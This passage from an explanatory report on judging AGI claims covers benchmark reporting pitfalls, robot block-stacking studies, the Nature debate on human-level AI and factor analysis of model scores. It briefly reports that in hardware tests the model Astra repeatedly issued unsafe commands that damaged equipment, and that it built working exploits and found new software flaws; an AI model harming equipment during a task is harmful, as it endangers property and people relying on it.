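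A harness that adds tools weakens the comparison with people. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

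ARC Prize was consistent with its earlier position when it declined to call Astra AGI. At the benchmark's launch, when the leading models scored below 1%, it had said that a full score would not be proof of AGI. In April, it had also used the gap between people and machines on these games as evidence that AGI had not arrived. The two positions are consistent if learning such games efficiently is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

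### Attempts, limits and prompts

The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. A developer could truthfully advertise 99.2% for Astra beside 55.9% for Sol, but the gap would look 11 points wider than it is when both models get one attempt.

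The gain from extra attempts also shows how a system fails. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Sol's success rate within four attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 0.96, or 96%

The actual figure was 68.7%, so Sol must have kept failing at many of the same tasks. More attempts help much less when a task is beyond the model than when the model failed by chance.

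Whether it is fair to allow four attempts at a task depends on what the system will be used for. An attacker trying to break into a computer may need to succeed only once, and can see when an attempt has worked. But an accountant has to give a client one correct tax return, and can't leave the client to pick it out of four.

Reporting the best of several runs has a similar but smaller effect. OpenAI's launch scores are "the maximum at any effort". Suppose a model's true score is 60% at all six levels of effort, and chance moves each run's score with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of the six would average about 62.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's six scores with the second harness average 98.3%, and OpenAI reported the highest, 99.9%, on its launch page.

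A limit on the length of a run can lower a score. On a new set of cybersecurity tasks, Sol scored 5.5% when the testers stopped it after 300 turns and 11.5% with looser limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's score with the 300-turn limit and a little over three times its score with the looser limits.

The prompt can also affect a score. For the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". The company says the message resembles one in its Codex product and that nobody optimised it for the test, so it was reasonable to include. But the launch page doesn't give Astra's score without the message. Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of the test, within 0.2 points of two Claude models, so even a tiny effect from the prompt could change their order.

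### Old questions and fresh ones

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Outsiders can seldom inspect that data.

A model's output can contain evidence that it was trained on benchmark material. Earlier ARC puzzles use coloured grids, and testers send the colours to the model as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour, but in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the training data.

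Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on similar ones. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them and train on the solutions that a program confirms as correct. After millions of these, an unseen puzzle may closely resemble ones the model has trained on. ARC Prize believes something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it, so it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

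Secret test tasks also become less secret with use. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize must send the semi-private games to the company's servers. It requires the company to agree not to retain them, and it disables web search so that the games can't leak through a model's searches. ARC Prize concedes that some games may still leak over time, and it plans to replace the benchmark about once a year.

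Another approach is to write questions about events that happened after the training data was collected. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original version, but it might have read about the flaws in it. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws, all from June to August 2026, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on the second version.

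The 61-point drop may be due to contamination, but the newer set may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow the required kind of attack, so 100% may be out of reach. Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both models could have read about the old flaws. A better check would be to test a model trained before any of the flaws became public on both sets. If its score fell by a similar amount, difficulty would be the likely explanation.

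The 39.0% is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 flaws. If we treat them as a random sample, the margin of error is about 21 points. Still, the 39.0% is a better guide than the 100% to what Astra can do with a flaw it hasn't read about. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, which it can't have done from memory.

### The figures that changed at launch

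Some of the published scores for Astra and its rivals changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page from 3 September with the page a day later.

| Figure | First copy, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
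| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also criticised the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination test and leaving out even the number of questions.

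The evidence of deliberate inflation is fairly weak. OpenAI reversed several of the changes, and others helped a competitor, with two Claude models gaining between 1 and 2 points on a health test. Astra's and Sol's hallucination rates also fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in the questions or the marking than a lucky rerun of Astra.

Two reported scores can also differ for the innocent reason that they come from different runs. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, and the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both scores, the first at max effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI had probably just switched to the better run, as its policy of reporting the maximum allows.

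Reuel and Hardy's complaint about missing details is harder to answer. If the hallucination test had 200 questions, 4.2% would be about eight errors and 2% would be four, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 questions, there would be 420 errors against 200, and something about the test must have changed. Readers can't tell which is the case without knowing the number of questions.

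Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal, because the model version, settings, harness and marking are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. This would take them very little work, since somebody must already know the reason for the revision.

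### Questions to ask of a published score

A developer who has run a test carefully should be able to answer all of these questions in a short note beside the score.

- Which version of the model took the test, at what level of effort, and can customers use that version at that setting?
- What did the harness let the model remember, and what tools did it provide? Did the people who built it know what the tasks would be?
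- Did the system it is compared with have the same tasks, harness, prompt and limits on time and turns? If people are the comparison, what could they remember and use?
- Is the score from one run, an average of several or the best of several? How many attempts did the model get at each task, and who or what picked the successful one?
- How many tasks were there, and what did the run cost?
- When did the tasks become public, and how does the model score on newer ones of similar difficulty?
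- If the score has changed since it first appeared, what changed in the test?

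## Judging a failure, such as a robot that cannot stack blocks

A failure is evidence against general capability only if a generally capable system would probably have succeeded. Success is probable only when the task falls under the definition of AGI in use, the test gives the system a fair chance to show the ability, and people, whom nearly everyone accepts as generally capable, rarely fail the task. If any of these conditions is not met, a generally capable system might well have failed too, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the failure barely changes the odds that the tested system is generally capable.

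The stacking test that Gato took was much harder than the block stacking that small children do, so it meets the last condition less clearly than it first seems to.

### Awkward blocks and a 20-second limit

The test comes from another DeepMind team, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*. They designed 152 different objects for 3D printing by stretching, slanting or tapering a cube, or giving it more sides. The robot arm faces a basket holding a red, a blue and a green block, and has 20 seconds to put the red one on the blue one. The green one is an obstacle. A stack counts only if it is still standing when the time runs out.

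The test uses the same five groups of blocks for every system. In the harder version, the training data does not include these shapes. The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for a stacking-only system that learned by imitating successful attempts.

| Group | Main difficulty | Success, shapes not in training | Success, shapes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the red block has slanted sides that defeat the gripper, and the blue one rolls | 23.0% | 75.5% |
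| 2 | the robot may have to turn the blue block over, using the red one as a tool | 39.3% | 60.8% |
| 3 | a long red block has to balance on a slanted blue one | 39.3% | 70.8% |
| 4 | both blocks are rectangular, but their centres must line up | 77.5% | 87.8% |
| 5 | the red block is nearly a cylinder and can roll off | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Average | | 49.0% | 74.6% |

Gato was tested on the harder version of the block-stacking test. DeepMind reported success rates of 24.5% on group 1, 50.5% on group 3 and 66.5% on group 5, and Gato's average was about 50%. The single-task system scored 49%, so Gato did as well even though it had also learned hundreds of simulated tasks.

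A score of 50% is close to what people achieved on the same task in simulation. Lee and colleagues hired four people with no connection to the project, who used a game pad and succeeded in 46.6% of 846 attempts. The simulated task seems about as hard as the real one, since one of the team's agents succeeded 56.0% of the time in simulation and 51.9% on the robot. Gato's misses don't prove that it lacks general intelligence, because the four adults also failed about half the time.

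The four operators could surely have stacked the blocks by hand, and failed because a game pad is a poor substitute for fingers. Gato's failures are harder to explain this way, because its training data included about 400,000 successful stacks with the robot's own controls, far more practice than the operators can have had.

The arm and gripper weren't the main reason the robot failed about half the time either, because the same robot did better with different training. When the training data included the test shapes, it succeeded in 74.6% of attempts, and a better learning method raised this to 81.6%. These systems also had more and better recordings to learn from, so familiarity with the shapes isn't the only difference.

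The training data explains more of the failure, because Gato learned by imitating a stacking agent built by Lee and colleagues, and the best agent of that kind succeeded in only 51.9% of attempts on unseen shapes. After DeepMind trained Gato further on ten demonstrations with the test blocks, Gato matched the agent it had imitated, and with 100 or 1,000 demonstrations it did better.

Gato was kept small so that it could send the robot 20 commands a second, and its size probably mattered too. In simulated stacking, the smallest of three versions learned clearly less well from new demonstrations than the two larger ones.

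### Blue on green

DeepMind's next experiment is more relevant to generality. Every robot recording in Gato's training data showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. The researchers now wanted Gato to stack blue on green, so they recorded 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and continued Gato's training on them. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained only on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

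The gap is good evidence that Gato's earlier training helped, though the other network's 0.5% success rate understates what it had learned. That network consistently moved towards the blue block and occasionally placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack. Gato's advantage may have been mostly in handling blocks rather than in learning the new goal.

The 500 demonstrations count against Gato. A person who can stack red on blue needs one sentence of instruction to switch to blue on green, and a clumsy gripper or a short time limit doesn't explain why Gato needed more. A system that has to train on each new goal is close to what people mean by a narrow one, even if no recording had ever shown it that the goal could change.

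### Robots in late 2026

Language models have since largely removed this weakness, because they can take the goal from an instruction. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues put GPT-6 Astra in control of a simulated two-armed robot without training it for the job. The model received camera images and output the next position for each hand. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. The best of the 40 specialised robot-control models on the public leaderboard scored 19.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same set-up as GPT-6 Astra.

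A few weeks later, *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra a better harness. The model could write a line of code to get an object's position instead of guessing distances from a picture. A separate vision program outlined the object in several camera images, and geometry turned the outlines into a position, often accurate to a few millimetres. Astra's success rate was 69.9% without task-specific advice and 85.0% with about a page of written guidance for most tasks.

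| Task | Best specialised model, September | Astra, Zhang and colleagues | Astra, Gao and colleagues, no guidance | Astra, Gao and colleagues, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks as instructed | 2.7% | 40% | 97% | – |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 0.7% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 59.3% | 0% | 80% | 97% |
| Build a tower | 78.7% | 2% | 47% | 97% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 90.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

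Besides using a different harness, Gao and colleagues let the model reason for longer and ran their own tests on public layouts. But in their comparisons, raising the reasoning effort by one level added only about 5 points, so the better tools probably account for most of the gap between the two Astra results. Their overall score is also credible, because another agent scored 68.9% in RoboDojo's official evaluation of 30 October.

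The simulator pauses while the model generates a response, but a real conveyor belt would keep moving. On real robots, Gao and colleagues' system stacked blocks in 9 of 10 attempts and succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts across nine tasks. It used a different model, GPT-6.1-Terra, to write the code. Zhang and colleagues, however, stopped their hardware tests after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment.

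The claim that AI can't stack blocks is out of date, although these systems can't yet be trusted alone with fragile objects. The most common remaining problem is that objects slip out of the gripper. Astra failed to put tools away in a toolbox in all 30 attempts, but this counts less against Astra because the pliers never went in during Gao and colleagues' own scripted tests either.

### A finished tower that scored 10 out of 100

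In one tower-building run, Astra had to stack eight pieces. A long board had to rest on one pair of pillars and a shorter board on a second pair above it, with a plate and then a prism on top. After 635 of the 1,050 steps allowed, all eight pieces were in place and both arms were back at their starting positions, but the simulator did not register a success. Astra adjusted the plate, then took the top of the tower apart to try another design, and gave up at step 1,029. The run counted as a failure, with 10 points out of 100.

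Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the two lower pillars. Both came from the left half of the table, and the simulator apparently gives credit only if one comes from each half. The instructions didn't mention this. A person who finished the tower and saw that the score hadn't changed might well have started taking it apart too.

Without guidance, Astra failed 16 of its 30 tower runs, for an official success rate of 47%. In five of the failed runs, it finished the tower using both lower pillars from one side. In another five, it stacked all eight pieces but got no credit, once perhaps because a pillar was about 3 cm off centre. Counting these ten runs, Astra stacked all the pieces in 24 of 30 runs, or 80%.

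The mahjong task is a more extreme case. The instructions didn't say which tile to place, and Astra chose the wrong one in all 30 runs. With one page of guidance that named the right tile, Astra succeeded in all 30. A reader who saw only the 0% would probably have concluded that Astra lacked the dexterity to place the tile.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that many things that are hard for people, such as playing draughts well, are easy for computers, while seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old is very hard for them. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills that feel effortless to us rely on the most biological machinery.

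Astra's results in autumn 2026 fit the pattern. It built the tower in 2% of trials in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but in Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) it solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, at under $3 each on average. Gao and colleagues found that Astra did far better once software measured the distances for it, which suggests that part of its difficulty is judging distance, something people do without noticing.

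A definition of AGI should include physical skill if the claim is about most human work, because that work includes jobs such as bricklaying. Many researchers leave physical skill out, and so does "Levels of AGI", because a person who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent. Either choice is reasonable if people make it before they see the results.

Even when a definition of AGI leaves out physical skill, some of a robot's failures still count. Stacking also requires a system to see where each block is, judge whether a shape will balance and choose a sensible order, and most of the non-physical definitions include these abilities. An evaluator could test them separately by having the model tell a person how to stack the blocks. If the model then said to balance the long board on the prism, a bad gripper could not explain the mistake.

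### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine with the underlying ability may still fail where people succeed because of a superficial limit, such as how it receives the image or has to give its answer.

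Researchers can also assume too quickly that a system needs whatever people have. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a case study in which feedback mechanisms turned out to be possibly unnecessary for a kind of visual reasoning, contrary to earlier suggestions.

The distinction is useful but easy to abuse, because a developer can always say that a failed model had the ability but didn't show it. That claim needs evidence, and the best evidence comes from removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. OpenAI did this when it let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3, and the model's low score nearly tripled. If a score stays low after the obstacle is removed, the obstacle does not explain the failure, or explains only part of it.

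Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) led to a public argument over how to judge a failure. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of characters cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy collapsed and they also wrote less. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental problem with reasoning.

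Critics blamed the format, which required models to list every move. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. Even at five tokens per move, the list would take over 160,000 tokens, more than the models of the time could write in one answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported a preliminary test in which several models instead wrote a short program to print the moves, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them by reasoning better.

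Apple's researchers had a good answer to part of this. They had also given the models the algorithm, so the models only had to carry out the steps, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle that needs fewer moves. And a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write one from memory.

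The two sides were mostly measuring different abilities. The models of 2025 could state the method but couldn't reliably carry it out by hand over a long series of steps. This was a real weakness, not just an effect of output limits. It is much less clear that it counted against general intelligence, because people are bad at it too. At one move a second, a person would need over nine hours for 15 disks, and few people would finish without a mistake.

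### Right answers marked wrong

An apparent failure may also be the result of an examiner's mistake. When Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra's physics answers, they marked several wrong besides the one it finally failed. They consulted the experts who had set those problems, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answers to those problems all proved right once the solutions were corrected.

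This becomes more common as models improve. Suppose that a test has 1,000 problems and the answer key is wrong for 40 of them. A model that is truly right on 60% of problems loses 400 marks through its own errors and about 24 through the key, so the key accounts for 6% of its apparent failures. A model that is right on 98% loses 20 through its own errors and about 39 through the key. Two thirds of its apparent failures are then correct answers. (The example assumes that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key.)

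Even the genuine failures differed in kind. Claude Opus 5.5 got no mark for one problem because it kept reaching its output limit, but it solved the same problem in another run without web access, so we can learn very little from that failure about its ability in physics. In its run without web access, Astra made a real error of judgement by dismissing two problems as impossible. The one problem that no model solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording.

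None of these would count for much against general capability anyway, because nearly everyone would score zero on the 50 problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50.

### The argument in Nature

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models have general intelligence. They start with a common definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and emphasize "almost". No individual can do every cognitive task, and experts make mistakes in their own fields. They argue that if we don't require people to be perfect or to master every task, we can't require it of machines.

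The authors would judge a machine as we judge a stranger, by letting evidence accumulate. Johnson, who described the article for their university, sets out their three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, including olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. The authors think the best models have reached the first two tiers.

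This lets them answer many objections in the same way. To the objection that models confidently state falsehoods, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models need far more data than children, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took one year. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that a bodiless alien we knew only by radio could still be intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.

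Philosophers soon objected, many of them in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. He wrote that an alien talking to us by radio might be intelligent, but by their definition it would not have AGI if motor control is among the core human abilities. The authors could consistently reply that motor control isn't cognitive, but they would need an argument for that, and the example of Hawking isn't one.

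Will Conner thought the replies were hasty. Those who say that intelligence needs a body often mean that it needs to act and learn from the results, and Hawking did have a body. This version of the objection is better, and experiments can address it. Zhang and colleagues reversed the directions of Astra's controls, with no explanation beyond changed limits in the tool's description. Astra still picked up the object in four of eight layouts where it had always succeeded before, and in one of those four it noted that it had been judging forward and back the wrong way round. Eight attempts are weak evidence, but a system that could not learn from feedback should have failed them all.

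Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. We can infer more from a person's answers because we know roughly what kind of thing a person is. He is right, and Chollet makes much the same point about chess programs. But no developer could store answers to problems that nobody has written yet, so success on new tasks is much harder to explain by stored answers.

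*Turing cycles*, a blog post, objects to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence. It calls such intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. If that is right, failure at one ability is only weak evidence about the rest.

Chen and colleagues are right that a single failure can't settle whether a system has general intelligence. No human can master every field, so a model can be excused for not reading Hittite. Their argument is less convincing when a model fails at something nearly everyone can do, such as remembering what someone said five minutes ago.

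### Failures that do count

A failure means little unless it is systematic. When Gao and colleagues ran the same robot episodes twice, with small changes to the harness that made no overall difference, 15 to 19% of the episodes changed from success to failure or the reverse. A single video of a robot dropping or stacking a block is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

The failure should also persist under good elicitation and changes to the task. Suppose that a general system would fail one version of a task with probability 0.3, and a narrow one with probability 0.9. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the system is general should fall to 25% after one failure. After failures on four versions that could go wrong independently, the odds are (1/3)⁴, or 1 to 81, and the probability is about 1%. The versions have to differ in whatever might incidentally make a general system fail.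 If the same faulty camera could have spoiled all four, the observer should stay near 25%.

Astra's trouble with demonstrations is a good case to examine this way. Zhang and colleagues showed it one example of each task, with the objects in different places, and expected it to do better. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. This failure looks serious because people usually improve after watching a task done once, and learning from examples is central to Chollet's definition.

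However, Astra can evidently use past experience when somebody has written down what mattered. Gao and colleagues' pages of guidance, which came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, raised its successes from 667 to 864 out of 1,020. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have done worse with the demonstrations because it copied positions that no longer applied. The failure would be much stronger evidence if Astra still did not benefit from demonstrations with a better harness, several formats and objects in the same places.

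Chandra and colleagues describe another candidate. In their experience, current agents are poor at dropping a physics problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is still interesting. They could not quantify this, and most people couldn't do it in physics either. But almost everyone does it in daily life, so a test with household problems would be more informative than one with physics problems.

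In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for forming lasting memories. This failure comes closest to meeting every condition. It affected every subject and every user, no prompt could fix it, and people without brain injuries hardly ever have it. Software that keeps notes can partly make up for it, so how much the failure still counts depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its notes.

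## When scores on many tasks do show a general ability

Task counts are stronger evidence of a general ability when we look at many AI models together, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks ranked the models tested on them. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. For benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, the median was still 0.68.

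If scores on very different tests rise and fall together, a single ability may be responsible for all of them. This is the best defence of task counts, because it would then matter much less that nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from. Even a haphazard collection of tests would reflect the ability, and the quirks of individual tests would partly cancel out in a large total.

### One factor behind many scores

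Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between two such tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50.

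Factor analysis finds the smallest number of unseen quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations among a set of tests. In the simplest case there is one factor. Each test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor, and the part of each score that the factor doesn't account for is specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings.

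Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. Their correlations are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A researcher who sees only these correlations can work out the loadings. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of the first loading. A squared loading is the share of the variance in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, which average about 65%. With ten tests there are 45 correlations and only ten loadings to explain them, so a single factor can easily fail to fit.

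Many AI researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. It doesn't set aside the part of each score that is specific to that test, so its percentages tend to be higher. With the same correlations, the first component in this example captures 76% of the variance.

### Two models and three items

Item-response theory applies the same idea to single questions, or items. Educational testers use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. The chance that a test-taker gets an item right is

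P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its slope, which determines how sharply the item separates able test-takers from less able ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

In this invented example, model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 0. On the medium item, a(θ − b) is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for model A, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%.

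| Item | Slope a | Difficulty b | Model A (θ = 1) | Model B (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −2 | 95% | 88% |
| Medium | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 12% | 5% |
| Expected number right | | | 1.80 | 1.20 |

Model A has the better chance on every item, as must happen whenever the slopes are positive, so its expected count is higher on any set of items. If one ability governs all the scores, even a badly chosen benchmark will rank the models correctly, apart from random error.

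But the count depends on how hard the items are. Model A would score 95% if every item were like the easy one and 12% if every item were like the hard one. A count can therefore be a good guide to which of two models is more able but no guide to how close either is to AGI.

The formula also lets researchers compare models that took different tests. If A took only the hard item and B only the easy one, their raw scores would put B far ahead. Researchers can allow for the difference in difficulty once other models' results on both items have shown how hard each is.

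### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this formula to combine 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Each benchmark takes the place of an item, and P becomes the expected score on that benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Like Elo ratings in chess, these scores have no maximum, so they are not percentages.

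Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A 20-point gain on one test and a 47-point gain on another can therefore reflect the same improvement in the model.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The exceptions followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images.

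The same researchers also compared their capability estimates with the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variance. The median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. Part of the agreement may arise only because newer models do better on both measures, but the comparison is still good evidence that combining many tests gives a better estimate than relying on one.

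### From GPT-3 to the models of 2025

The early studies of common factors are now mainly of historical interest because the models they cover are no longer at the frontier. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed GPT-3 and its contemporaries and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models, half of them with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and found a single strong general factor. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variance and three captured about 97%.

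Newer studies still find a large common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also finds one among models released up to December 2025, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds one among 4,395 openly available models.

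| Study | Models | Tests | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 66% by a general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | nearly 80% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores | 5 benchmarks | 90% by the first component |
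| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of the shared variance by the largest of five factors |

The highest figure comes from the fewest tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied set of benchmarks from 2023 onwards, and its first component captured only about half of the variance. That is a lot for one number, but models can still differ considerably in what they are good at.

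The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three as a sign that researchers haven't met the method's preconditions, such as a broad enough set of tests. The result can also depend on how the researcher models the scores. Using the same models and questions, Kearns found that one factor dominated when scores were assumed to rise with ability in a straight line, but with S-shaped curves the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance.

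### Why the scores go together

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Something similar could explain part of the correlation between AI models' scores on different tests, since newer and larger models tend to do better on every test.

When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component captured 77% of the variance instead of 90%. Kearns removed the effect of model size, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date and model size therefore explain some of the pattern, but far from all of it.

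Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory stand-in for size. This seems too strong, because size helps make a model more able, so removing its effect also removes some of the ability. Similarly, if we compared only children of the same age, we would miss most of what children learn as they grow up. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor.

Test scores can also correlate without any general ability, an objection to *g* that Krakauer traces to Godfrey Thomson in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and every test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, half of what each one measures, so their correlation will be about 0.5. That is roughly the correlation psychologists find in people, even though this example contains no general ability. Language models train on much the same internet text,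 so they could easily pick up overlapping skills.

Thomson's objection is less serious for a task count than it seems, because a model that has more of the 100 skills will do better on almost any test that draws on them, whether or not we call the total an ability. But this reasoning doesn't extend to tasks that need a skill outside the 100.

Developers' priorities could have a similar effect. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is a second, smaller component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, mostly Claude models, are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.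 This fits Anthropic's focus on coding, though the component was only borderline statistically significant.

Someone choosing a model for ordinary office work may not care whether we live in a contingent world, but the question matters a great deal for claims about AGI. In a contingent world, a model can score very well on everything developers have worked on and still be poor at whatever they have neglected.

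### What a common factor leaves out

A factor describes differences between models, so a task drops out of the analysis if every model fails it completely or every model gets full marks. If every model of 2025 had scored zero for forming lasting memories, as GPT-5 did, one factor could still have explained 90% of the variance, and the factor analysis would not have shown the gap.

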